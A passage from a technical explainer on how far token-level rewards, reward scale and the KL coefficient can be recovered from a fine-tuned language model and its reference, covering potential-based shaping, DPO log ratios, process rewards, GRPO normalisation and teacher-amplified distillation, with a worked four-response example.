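The fourth column shows a different scheme, which gives a reward of ln 2 for each "a" in an unbroken run from the start. All three columns have the same optimal policy as the original example, so someone who sees only the policy can't tell whether the developers gave the reward at the end or along the way.

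The two ways of distributing reward across tokens also give each response the same total. The totals in the last column are 0.693 lower for every response because of the prompt offset.

### One free number for every unfinished text

Potential-based shaping describes all of these changes. Choose a function Φ that assigns a number to every state and is zero at every terminal state, and define a new reward:

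r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is zero at the end of a response, changes the soft values from V to V − Φ. The extra terms cancel in the equation for the log ratio, so the optimal policy stays the same. Conversely, if two rewards r and r′ have the same optimal policy, with the same reference and β, subtracting one log-ratio equation from the other gives r′ − r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their soft values, V − V′. Both soft values are zero at the end of a response, so Φ is too.

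A policy therefore determines the token rewards except for one free number per unfinished text. The example has six token rewards and three unfinished texts (the prompt alone, "a" and "b"). The policy supplies one independent probability at each, which leaves three free numbers. In the style tasks from Ziegler and colleagues, which use 24-token continuations, each prompt has about 10¹⁰⁸ free numbers.

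Almost all of that freedom disappears when we add up a response. Each intermediate state contributes +Φ as one token arrives there and −Φ as the next token leaves, so the sum telescopes:

Σ r′ = Σ r + Φ(end) − Φ(x) = Σ r − Φ(x)

The free number at the prompt is therefore the negative of the prompt offset. The other free numbers change only how the total reward is split among tokens.

Choosing Φ = V gives the log-ratio reward. Its soft value is V − V = 0 in every state, which distinguishes it from the other rewards in its equivalence class. Because the soft value is zero, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy equals 1 at each choice of token. This is the previous section's normalisation rule applied one token at a time.

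Shaping is harmless only if Φ has the same value at the end of every response. If that value isn't zero, it only adds to the prompt offset. If Φ could differ between finished responses, shaping could turn any reward into any other. In the example, setting Φ to −ln 4 at aa, −ln 2 at ab and zero elsewhere would erase the end-only reward, and the best policy would be the reference. Rafailov and colleagues leave this condition out of their definition of equivalent rewards, but they assume a soft value of zero at all terminal states in their theorem, which satisfies it.

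### The general theorems

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of any Markov decision process, and text generation is a special case of such a process. If future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the shaping term becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Economists found the same ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, a person repeatedly picks the option with the highest total of immediate payoff, expected future value and a random private shock, and the economist sees only the choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that when the shocks follow a standard Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities match those of an agent that earns a bonus for the entropy of its policy. (An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, apart from a constant.)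 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that such choices determine payoffs only up to a potential.

The split between reward and potential remains ambiguous even when it is built into a neural network. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2017) trains one function for the reward and another for the potential, then combines them into a score that helps distinguish an expert's actions from a learner's. Kang shows that, at perfect convergence with deterministic transitions, this score equals the logarithm of the expert's policy, which is the advantage in this setting. The advantage was already available from the expert's choices, and dividing it into a reward and a potential requires further assumptions.

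Skalse and colleagues also cover random transitions, where an action can lead to several states. A designer can then raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another while keeping the action's average reward the same. This further change isn't possible for text, because each token leads to one state.

They also find that the total rewards of complete trajectories determine the reward up to shaping with a potential of zero at the start, apart from rewards in states that can never occur. To prove this for text, suppose two token rewards give every complete response the same total, and let Φ(s) be the difference between their running totals when the text reaches s. Each text has only one history, so Φ is well defined, and it is zero at the prompt and at every ending. So even someone who knew the exact reward of every complete response, including the prompt offset, would not know how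 that reward was divided among the tokens.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the theory to infinite sets of states and actions, where single actions can have probability zero. It proves that adding a reward h leaves the distribution of trajectories unchanged if and only if h is a shaping term plus an arbitrary change on events of probability zero. In a language model, such events would be tokens to which the reference policy assigns zero probability. Equivalently, if h were the only reward and there were no penalty, no action that the policy might take would have an advantage over any other. Shaping raises the reward for some tokens and lowers it for others, but it never makes one choice better than another overall.

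### Why the logits do not settle the matter

A network produces a number called a logit for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Logits contain slightly more information than probabilities, so some researchers have looked for the missing part of the reward in the logits.

The idea rests on the soft Q-function, the value of choosing a particular token in a particular state. In Rafailov and colleagues' convention, which includes the reference policy, it is

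Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′)

and the optimal policy is the softmax of Q/β. Any language model's logits can therefore serve as the optimal Q-function for some reward. The researchers also prove that, in the token-level process, rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one. Given the reward, we can compute Q backwards from the ends of the responses. Given Q, we can compute V(s) as β log Σ_a exp(Q(s, a)/β) and solve for the reward.

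That doesn't make the reward recoverable from the policy, because many Q-functions give the same policy. Adding the same number to all the logits in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged. With the end-only reward in the example, Q after a first "a" is 0.693 for a second "a" and 0 for "b". A network with logits of 5.693 and 5 has the same policy. But if we read those logits as Q-values, the reward for both second tokens appears to be 5 higher, and the reward for the first "a" appears to be 5 lower. This arbitrary shift is the potential Φ again, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

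Ordinary next-token training can't determine the shift, since its loss depends only on probabilities. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds to that loss a temporal-difference term that links the values of successive states. Such a regulariser can favour some shifts over others, but that preference doesn't come from the text the model imitates.

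### Finding the mistake in a summary

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether DPO, which learns from comparisons of whole responses, also learns which tokens matter. They trained a model on summaries of Reddit posts, then gave it two summaries of a post about a job interview. One was correct. In the other, they had changed the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. They then coloured each token by β times its log ratio.

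The altered words stood out, while the scores of the other tokens barely changed. The model also flagged the second error in a text that already contained the first. In two more examples, it flagged an invented "busted knee" and a wrong mention of an iPhone. These results are promising, but they come from a few hand-picked cases, and the researchers call for a larger study.

The token log ratios are identified, given the two models and β. If the policy is optimal, they are its advantages, which don't change under shaping. Calling them token rewards is a convention. In the example, the first "a" has a score of 0.405 even if the developers gave no reward until the end of the response. A score of 0 can also be misleading. After a first "b", both possible second tokens score 0, although every response that starts with "b" gets the lowest reward. The score of the "b" already reflects that low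 reward, and the choice of second token doesn't change it.

Advantages also depend on what the reference policy would have written next. If we use the reference from the previous section that gives aa probability 0.7 and each other response 0.1, the same reward gives the tokens of aa scores of 0.159 and 0.065, instead of 0.405 and 0.288. The first token's share of the credit rises from 58% to 71%. A coloured summary is therefore best read as showing where the fine-tuned model's choices differ from the reference's.

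### Process rewards without step labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the whole solution. Training a process reward model takes a lot of compute. A common way to label a step is to sample several continuations from it and check how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, that takes 80 extra samples per problem.

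In *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that labels for individual steps are unnecessary. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 33,000 mathematics problems, each with eight solutions labelled by whether the final answer was right. The model's score for a complete solution was β times its log ratio, summed over tokens, and its score for a step was the part of that sum from the step's tokens.

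The justification is an identity about unfinished solutions. Add up β times the log ratios of the tokens so far, and the result is

β log E_ref[exp(r_θ(y)/β)]

where r_θ(y) is the implicit reward of a complete response and the average runs over the ways the reference policy might finish the text. In the example, the text "a" has a score of 0.405. Its two possible endings have implicit rewards of 0.693 and 0, whose exponentials are 2 and 1, and the logarithm of their average is also 0.405.

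Yuan and colleagues call this an exact expectation of the outcome reward. It is exact for the network's own reward r_θ, and it holds for any two language models, trained or not, because the proof needs only the fact that probabilities sum to one. A high score indicates that the solution is heading for a correct answer only to the extent that r_θ tracks correctness. The paper's second result is that the score lies between the plain average and the maximum of r_θ over possible endings. The researchers take this as a reason to expect better estimates than sampling gives, but both bounds depend on r_θ and not on the true outcomes.

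The scores did work well in practice. The researchers had three models, including the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and used the process rewards to choose among them. Their method did better than their own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling. Math-Shepherd's labelling alone took about 39 times as much computation as training an outcome model. Extra training on these labels brought no improvement.

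The researchers scored each solution in the test by its lowest step reward, which depends heavily on how reward is split between tokens. If each token in the example is a step, the lowest log-ratio reward is 0.288 for aa and −0.693 for ba, so aa ranks higher. If the end-only reward is instead shaped with Φ = −1 after a first "a", the tokens of aa earn −1 and 2.386, while those of ba still earn 0 and 0. Now ba ranks higher, although the totals and the optimal policy are unchanged. The rule gives a definite answer only because the researchers defined a process reward as an advantage. They note that others define it as the correctness of a step or as the Q-value itself.

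The zero point also matters, because one of the training losses treats the score as the log-odds that a solution is correct. Normalisation limits how high that score can go. If the reference policy solves a problem half the time, correct solutions can become at most twice as probable on average. With the paper's β of 0.05, the model's estimated probability of correctness, averaged over new correct solutions from the reference, then can't exceed about 51%. Wrong solutions can score far lower, so the ranking may still be excellent even though the estimate isn't usable as a probability.

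The researchers also found that they could drop the reference model with little or no loss of accuracy if the starting model had already gone through preference training. The score is then β log π, which is no longer the advantage under the KL penalty. The good results therefore show that the scores help to select solutions, but not that they help because they are advantages.

### Rewards read from raw logits

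Some work from 2025 and 2026 derives a reward without a fine-tuned pair. It treats an existing model as an expert and its logits as a soft Q-function, then uses the resulting "endogenous" reward to train the model on its own output.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LC-ERD*, define such a reward for each reasoning step:

r̃ = α log π_base(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)

Here α is a temperature, π_base is the original model, and V comes from its raw logits. The first term is identified, but the other two change with the free shift in the logits, so the reward of a single step depends partly on an arbitrary feature of how the network represents its probabilities.

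*LC-ERD* then adds a shaping term whose potential is V(s) minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the current policy and a consensus of the model's own successful solutions. Adding this term to the earlier reward cancels V(s) and γV(s′), leaving the log-probability plus a change in the KL divergence. The final reward no longer depends on the logit shift, but it also contains nothing that only the logits could supply.

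The paper reports gains in reasoning accuracy of 8.5% to 14.2% over standard endogenous rewards. By the shaping theorem, if the potential stays fixed and is zero at the end, the KL part of the reward can change how fast a model learns but not which policy is best. The gains may come from two other parts of the method, which bring in information that the original policy's probabilities don't contain. The method keeps only solutions that pass a check, and a second loss pulls the model's logits towards those of the consensus. This loss uses squared differences between raw logits, so it would penalise two networks with identical probabilities and shifted logits.

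Suppose instead that a developer trains on the endogenous reward alone. With an entropy bonus of matching weight, the policy the reward came from is already optimal, so training cannot improve it. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the most probable text. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove this for a single token in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. The expected log-probability is a weighted average of the options' log-probabilities, so it is highest when all the weight is on the most probable token. They call the resulting drift towards formulaic writing "triviality bias".

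Their remedy brings back a reference. They fine-tune a model on good examples of writing and give each token the reward

log π_s + k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log (π_s/π_b)

where π_s is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model, π_b is its probability under the original model, and k and λ are positive constants. The last factor is the familiar log ratio. The weight in front of it shrinks to zero for tokens that the fine-tuned model considers nearly certain.

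Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its score on LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, from 74.7 to 83.1. Further training raised it to 84.5 with plain log-probabilities as the reward and to 86.3 with the corrected reward. On six mathematics benchmarks, a related model's average rose from 44.1 after fine-tuning to 48.9 with plain log-probabilities and 50.2 with the corrected reward. Plain log-probabilities were therefore useful despite their bias, perhaps because training included a KL penalty and added a good human-chosen example to each group of responses.

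Both parts of this reward are computed from probabilities, so it has no hidden logit shift. But the weight changes from token to token, so the weighted log ratios no longer sum to the log ratio of the response. The corrected reward is a new training target, and the theorems about implicit rewards don't determine which policy it favours.

### When the split changes the result

How reward is split between tokens doesn't matter when a method uses only the total rewards of complete responses to one prompt. It also doesn't matter for retraining the same kind of policy, and some measures of the distance between two rewards ignore shaping by design. The split does matter when a method stops in the middle of a response or adds up the token rewards differently.

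**Comparing partial responses.** Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of fragments, including comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, would determine every reward exactly. In the example, people would prefer a first "a" to an empty text 50% of the time under the end-only reward, 67% of the time if each "a" earns ln 2, and 60% of the time under the log-ratio reward. This assumes that people judge a fragment by the reward it has collected so far. If they judge it by how promising it looks, their choices reveal something closer to the advantage, which does not determine how the reward is split between tokens.

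A step-by-step search that keeps the partial response with the most reward so far can end up with a response that has less total reward. For example, shaping the end-only reward with Φ = 2 after a first "b" gives that token a reward of 2 and whatever follows it a reward of −2. A greedy search then picks "b" and finishes with a total of 0, although "aa" would have given 1.386. Adding the soft value of the state reached to the reward so far corrects the error, because the shaping lowers the soft value after "b" to −2.

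Rafailov and colleagues consider a search that scores a partial response by adding the reward so far, β times the reference model's log-probability, and the soft value. They show that this score equals β times the policy's log-probability plus a constant, so searching for high-probability text is equivalent to this kind of reward search. In a test on 256 Reddit posts, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Keeping five candidates at a time instead of one raised the model's win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. With even more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The researchers took this as a sign that the search had begun to exploit errors in the learned reward.

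Wang and colleagues divide each response's total reward by its number of tokens, as many training methods do. The prompt offset can then change which response ranks higher, though it can't change a ranking by total reward. Suppose a 10-token response has a total of 2 and a 20-token response has a total of 3. The shorter one has the higher average, 0.2 against 0.15. If we subtract 10 from both totals, the averages become −0.8 and −0.35, and the longer one ranks higher. The zero point of log ratios is set by convention, so a ranking by average log ratio depends on that convention.

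The shaping terms telescope only if they use the same discount factor as the total. If a developer shapes with γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) but adds up the rewards without discounting, each intermediate state adds −(1 − γ)Φ to the total. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 10 after a first "a", each response that begins with "a" loses 1 point. The total for ab drops from 0.693 to −0.307, below the total of 0 for ba.

The *Length Value Model* shows how this could happen in practice. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, train a network to predict a discounted cost that depends on how many tokens remain, with values between −1 and 0, and propose it as a shaping potential. In training without discounting, those negative potentials would leave a small positive reward at each intermediate token and so would favour longer responses. Discounting also changes what a log ratio means. If the developers discounted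 future rewards, the undiscounted sum of token log ratios is no longer the total reward minus a constant. (It also means that policies trained under two different discount factors can reveal more about a reward than one policy can.)

The token rewards in the example are equivalent for two-token responses, but they train different policies if responses must stop after one token. The end-only reward then favors neither token, so the best policy chooses "a" half the time. With the log-ratio reward, the best policy chooses "a" 75% of the time, and with the reward that had Φ = 2 after "b", it chooses "b" 88% of the time. The policies differ because the new limit turns intermediate states into endings, where the rewards' potentials are not zero.

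A new reference policy causes a subtler problem. Some methods steer a large model by multiplying its token probabilities by the ratio π/π_ref from a smaller pair. Suppose the example's models are the small pair, and the large model is the one that gives aa a probability of 0.7 and so starts with "a" 80% of the time. Steering raises this to 92.3%, but the best policy for the original reward would choose "a" 93.75% of the time. The two differ because the small pair's advantages reflect how its own reference would continue, and the large model continues differently. Training the large model with the total log ratio of each complete response as the reward would avoid the error.

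The sum no longer telescopes when events are random. If an agent calls a tool and can't predict the result, the log ratio of the call contains the average soft value of the possible next states. Suppose success and failure are equally likely and lead to states with soft values of 1 and −1. The log ratio of the call is the same in both cases, although the soft values of the next states differ by 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the general formula, in which the total for a single trajectory has an extra term for luck that averages to zero.

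Rafailov and colleagues suggest using DPO to train web-browsing agents on comparisons of complete trajectories. Their derivation assumes deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover web pages that change unpredictably. DPO has no separate term for luck, so if people prefer a trajectory because its search happened to return a better page, the loss will credit the agent's tokens for that preference.

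## Reward scale, the KL coefficient and temperature

The reward scale can't be determined from a policy and its reference alone, because multiplying all rewards and the KL coefficient β by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Developers choose β and can record it, so the scale looks like the easiest of the three freedoms to remove. However, they need to record the β that converts log ratios into rewards, which may not be the number in the training script, because several different quantities are called "β" or "temperature".

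### Scaling the reward and the penalty together

For any positive number c, replace r with c · r and β with c · β in the training objective. The new score of a policy π is

(expected value of c · r under π) − c · β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = c · J(π)

Multiplying the reward r and the KL coefficient β by the same positive constant c multiplies every policy's score by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best. The formula for the optimal policy gives the same result, since exp(c · r/(c · β)) = exp(r/β) and Z(x) doesn't change.

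Conversely, suppose that r with coefficient β and r′ with coefficient β′ have the same optimal policy and reference. The inversion formula then gives

r/β − log Z = log ratio = r′/β′ − log Z′

so r/β and r′/β′ differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The two models determine r/β up to a prompt offset, and they determine nothing further about the rewards of whole responses.

In the four-response example, the log ratios of aa and ba differ by 1.386. The reward gap is 1.386 if β is 1, 0.139 if β is 0.1, and 13.9 if β is 10. If the developers double the rewards and leave β at 1, the exponentials become 16, 4, 1 and 1, and the optimal policy gives the four responses probabilities of 0.727, 0.182, 0.045 and 0.045. Halving β with the original rewards gives the same policy.

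Like the order of the responses, ratios of gaps don't depend on the scale. The gap between aa and ba is twice the gap between ab and ba for every choice of β. The scale matters once a reward meets another quantity with its own units. For example, if a developer adds the log ratios of two models to combine two goals, the model trained with the smaller β counts for more. (If two policies come from the same reward and reference, their log ratios reveal the ratio of their KL coefficients, but neither coefficient itself.)

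### Penalty, noise and sampling

The KL coefficient β belongs to training, where it sets the trade-off between the rewards of whole responses and the penalty.

The annotators' noise scale, s_a, is a property of the preference data. It measures how much their choices vary when the difference in reward stays the same.

During text generation, the software divides the model's logits by the sampling temperature, T, before applying the softmax. This makes each token's probability proportional to π(a|s)^(1/T). At T = 1 the model samples from the probabilities it learned, and as T approaches zero its chance of picking the most probable next token approaches 1.

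DPO code contains another number, usually called "beta", which multiplies the difference between two log ratios inside the loss. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also calls it a temperature. We call it the DPO coefficient, b, because it equals the KL coefficient only under a particular convention about the annotators.

### Rewards in units of annotator noise

Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives the relation between these numbers. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response is its reward plus a random error, which follows a Gumbel distribution with scale s_a. The annotator picks the response that makes the better impression. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

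σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/s_a)

The usual Bradley–Terry model sets s_a = 1, which gives the 80% preference for aa over ba in the example. With s_a = 2, people would choose aa 67% of the time, and doubling the rewards would bring the figure back to 80%. Preference labels therefore determine rewards in units of annotator noise, where one unit is the reward gap at which people choose the better response 73% of the time.

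Now let Δ be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. For an optimal policy the reward gap is β · Δ, so the probability of the observed choice is σ(β · Δ/s_a). The DPO loss has a single coefficient in that place, and so

b = β/s_a

(Kruzhilov writes λ for the KL coefficient and β for the DPO coefficient, so the formula there reads β = λ/s_a.)

Suppose a developer sets b to 0.1 and DPO fits an 80% preference perfectly. Then b · Δ is 1.386, so Δ is 13.86. If s_a is 1, the reward gap is 1.386 and the policy is optimal for a KL coefficient of 0.1. If s_a is 2, the reward gap is 2.773 and the policy is optimal for a KL coefficient of 0.2. The labels and the trained model are the same in both cases, so more labels of this kind would not show which value of s_a is correct.

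Noisier annotators also have the same effect as a stronger penalty. If the noise doubles while the true rewards stay the same, the 80% preference drops to 67% and the fitted Δ halves. The developer would have got the same policy from the original annotators by doubling b.

### How DPO's coefficient changes the length of a step

Multiplying a log ratio by b gives a reward in units of annotator noise only if training has fitted the labels. Kruzhilov shows that training can stop well short of fitting them, and that b affects where it stops.

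For a pair with gap Δ, the slope of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size b · σ(−b · Δ). At the start of training Δ is zero, so its size is b/2. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so dividing b by ten makes the first steps ten times smaller. In Kruzhilov's experiments, the first gradients were proportional to b to within about 2% over a twentyfold range.

Developers usually expect a smaller b to let the policy move further from the reference, because it represents a weaker penalty. Kruzhilov tested this on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with preference pairs from the public dataset HelpSteer3. The runs covered 14 values of b and all used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0002 for six passes through the data. The table below shows eight of the 14 results, measured on held-out data at the point in each run when the model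 ranked the pairs best, by a measure common to all runs. The last column is the product of the first and third.

| DPO coefficient b | KL from reference, per token | Mean Δ | b × mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16.2 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 | 0.24 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 0.38 |
| 0.005 | 0.842 | 120 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29.4 | 1.18 |
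| 0.3 | 0.010 | 12.3 | 3.7 |

The distance from the reference rises with b up to about 0.0025 and then falls, whereas the usual expectation is that it falls throughout.

The last column is the average reward gap someone would calculate from each model by trusting the nominal b. All the runs learned from the same labels, which fix b · Δ. If every run had fitted them, the column would be roughly constant, but its values differ by a factor of more than 400. Someone who had only the first model might conclude that the annotators had almost no preference between the responses.

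Kruzhilov explains the curve with a simple stopping rule. Training on a pair effectively ends when the slope falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for the noise in the updates, the decline of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting b · σ(−b · Δ) equal to τ gives the gap at which training stops:

Δ* = (1/b) · log(b/τ − 1), for b > 2τ

If b is at most 2τ, even the initial slope is below the tolerance, and the model barely moves from the reference. For larger b, Δ* rises to a peak at b ≈ 4.6τ and then falls. The observed peak lies between b = 0.0025 and b = 0.003, which implies a τ of about 0.0006. Fitting the whole curve's shape gives 0.00064, but this is a weak check because both estimates come from the same runs. The rule describes one idealised pair, and it predicts the curve's shape better than its height. At the peak it predicts a gap of about 460, three times the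 observed average.

The tolerance also depends on the learning rate, so the conversion from log ratios to rewards does too. Kruzhilov shows this with two runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback. The first used a b of 0.01, and the second used a b of 0.02 and half the learning rate. After six passes, their losses on held-out pairs were almost identical (0.521 and 0.522), but their KL divergences were 0.814 and 0.278, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. The DPO loss depends only on the product b · Δ, so it doesn't measure how far a policy has moved. The similar losses do suggest that the two runs learned reward gaps of similar size. In that case, multiplying each model's log ratios by its b puts the two models on a common scale, and the run with the weaker penalty has moved further, as the theory predicts.

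Most developers train language models with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so the factor b largely cancels. Kruzhilov estimates that, early in training, the cancellation fails only when b is around 0.00001 or lower, while common values are between 0.01 and 0.2. The rise and fall in the table therefore applies mostly to plain gradient descent.

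AdamW still doesn't make the conversion reliable. Without the factor b, the stopping rule becomes σ(−b · Δ) = τ. This makes b · Δ the same for every b, but its value depends on when training stops, not on how strongly the annotators agreed. Kruzhilov's proposed remedy, dividing the loss by b, has the same problem. It removes the effect on step size without moving the minimum, but training can still stop before reaching that minimum.

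### Sharpening responses or sharpening tokens

In the example, squaring each response's probability under the original policy and renormalising over all four responses gives the policy for doubled rewards. This works because the reference is uniform. Any other reference would also require dividing each squared probability by the response's reference probability before renormalising. Sampling at T = 1/2 is not equivalent, because it squares and renormalises the probabilities at each token rather than over whole responses.

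| Response | Original policy | Doubled reward | Sampling at T = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.72 |
| ab | 0.25 | 0.182 | 0.18 |
| ba | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| bb | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.05 |

Both methods give the same probabilities for the second token, including an 80% chance of "a" after a first "a". Their probabilities for the first token differ because of how they affect the soft values, which are originally 1.099 after "a" and 0 after "b" when the whole reward comes at the end. Lowering the temperature doubles the difference between these values to 2.197, which makes "a" nine times as likely as "b". Doubling the rewards instead raises the soft value after "a" to the logarithm of the average of 16 and 4, which is ln 10, or 2.303. That makes "a" ten times as likely.

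Soft values more than double because they give more extra weight to high rewards when rewards grow relative to β. This added weight raises the soft value after a first "a", where the two continuations have different rewards, but not after "b", where both continuations are equally good.

The discrepancy here is small, but it can reverse a preference. For example, a policy might give aa, ab, ba and bb probabilities of 0.44, 0.01, 0.275 and 0.275. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses and renormalizing makes the model start with "a" 56% of the time. Doing the same token by token lowers this to 40%, because "b" was already the likelier first token. As T approaches zero, token-by-token sampling always starts with "b", so it never produces aa, the policy's most probable response.

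An outsider who estimates probabilities from text sampled at T = 1/2 would therefore recover a reward that differs from the original by more than a scale factor. In the first example, the gap between aa and ab would double to 1.386, as it would under pure rescaling, but the gap between aa and ba would be 2.667 instead of 2.773. The ratio of the two gaps would fall from 2 to 1.92, a change that no choice of β could produce.

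### When each prompt has its own scale

Some training methods rescale rewards separately for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction is a harmless prompt offset, but the division gives each prompt its own reward scale.

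Suppose first that the standard deviation for a prompt is a fixed number d(x). The optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/(β · d(x)))

so the effective KL coefficient is β · d(x). If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It is 0.5 for a problem that the reference policy solves half the time and 0.0995 for one that it solves 1% of the time. With β = 1, the log ratios of correct and wrong answers would differ by 2 on the first problem and by 10.05 on the second. An outsider who took β at face value would conclude that the developers cared five times as much about the harder problem, although the reward was 1 for both.

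In GRPO the standard deviation comes from the current policy, so the scale also shifts during training. Assume large groups, the KL penalty used throughout, and updates that treat the standard deviation as a constant. The policy then stops changing when

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + 1/(β · √(p(1 − p)))

where p_ref is the reference's success rate. With β = 1 and p_ref = 0.01, training settles at a success rate of about 15%, and the log-ratio gap is 2.83, well below the 10.05 from the fixed scale. With p_ref = 0.5 the equation has no solution. As the success rate approaches 1, the standard deviation shrinks so quickly that the scaled reward keeps outrunning the penalty. Without the division, the success rate would have settled at 73%.

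The gap can't grow without limit, because real groups are finite. In a group of G responses with one wrong answer, the wrong answer's normalised reward is −√(G − 1). But the size of a GRPO-trained model's log ratios still depends on both how often the model succeeded on each prompt and what its developers rewarded.

Annotator noise can vary between prompts too. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* replaces s_a with a separate noise scale q(x) for each prompt. Choices then determine only the reward gap divided by q(x). An evenly split vote could mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that annotators' choices on that prompt are noisy.

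Known margins can sometimes separate the two. Suppose annotators also report how strongly they prefer a response, and each level of strength corresponds to a known margin in reward units. The model gives each comparison a score of (reward gap − margin)/q(x), where q(x) is the noise scale. The paper proves that the margins fail to identify this scale exactly when each response can be given a number such that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared. For example, take three comparisons, A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a margin of 1. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q(x), which reveals the noise scale. If the third margin were 2, the result would be zero for any q(x), and the scale would stay unknown.

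This requires several comparisons per prompt, but most prompts in the paper's training data have only one pair. The researchers therefore train a network to predict q(x) from the prompt and restrict its output to between 1/2 and 2. With margins and a correction for length, their method had a win rate of 68% against DPO on 400 HelpSteer3 prompts, with a reward model as judge. They don't claim that the network recovers the annotators' true noise, and they show that differences in how much response lengths vary can alone produce different fitted scales for two prompts.

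*SP2DPO* sets a separate DPO coefficient, b, for every preference pair. Three language models rated how large and how certain the difference between the responses was in each of 59,960 pairs, and these ratings were used to choose values of b between 0.03 and 0.3. A larger b is meant to produce a stronger update, for instance when one response contains a factual error. Reading b as the KL coefficient suggests the opposite, since a larger b then means a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

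Each reading is right for part of the training. At the start, a pair with b = 0.3 pushes the model ten times as hard as one with b = 0.03. The slope of its loss also shrinks sooner, so if both gaps grow equally, the pair with the smaller b pushes harder once Δ exceeds about 10. The pair with b = 0.3 needs only a tenth of the log-ratio gap to reach the same loss. Compared with DPO at a tuned global b, the method improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two of four models. No single coefficient would turn the log ratios of a model trained this way into rewards.

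### Amplifying a teacher's log ratio

Developers can also use the reward scale deliberately, to train a model harder on a reward that another model has already learned. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes responses and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each token. The objective is to minimise KL(π ‖ π_teacher). Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, point out that, for any reference policy, this is the same as maximising

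E_π[log(π_teacher/π_ref)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

This is the familiar objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log ratio as the reward. They then multiply that reward by a factor λ, which makes the optimal student proportional to

π_ref · (π_teacher/π_ref)^λ

With λ = 1 the student matches the teacher, and with λ between 0 and 1 it ends up between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1 it goes past the teacher, a method called ExOPD. If the teacher is optimal for some reward with KL coefficient β, the student's target is the optimal policy for the same reward with coefficient β/λ. The method doesn't require knowing the reward or β. If the example's policy is the teacher, λ = 1.25 raises the probability of aa from 0.5 to 0.564, and λ = 2 raises it to 0.727.

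That is the target for whole responses. In practice, Yang and colleagues credit each token with only its own log ratio and ignore its effect on later tokens. This doesn't change the target when λ is 1. For other values, the target becomes the token-by-token version, which gives aa a probability of 0.72 at λ = 2.

In the main test, the student was Qwen3-4B, and the teachers were copies of it trained with GRPO on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning had raised the teacher's average mathematics score from 15.4 to 46.0. Plain distillation brought the student to 46.5, and distillation with λ = 1.25 brought it to 48.0. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score only to 46.9. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, and responses grew longer as λ rose.

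Three later papers compared ExOPD with their own methods: *REOPD* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026), *D2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average scores for students with a single teacher. The benchmarks differ between papers, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Source | Student and task | Plain distillation | λ = 1.25 | Teacher |
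|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, code | 60.8 | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics, larger teacher | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |
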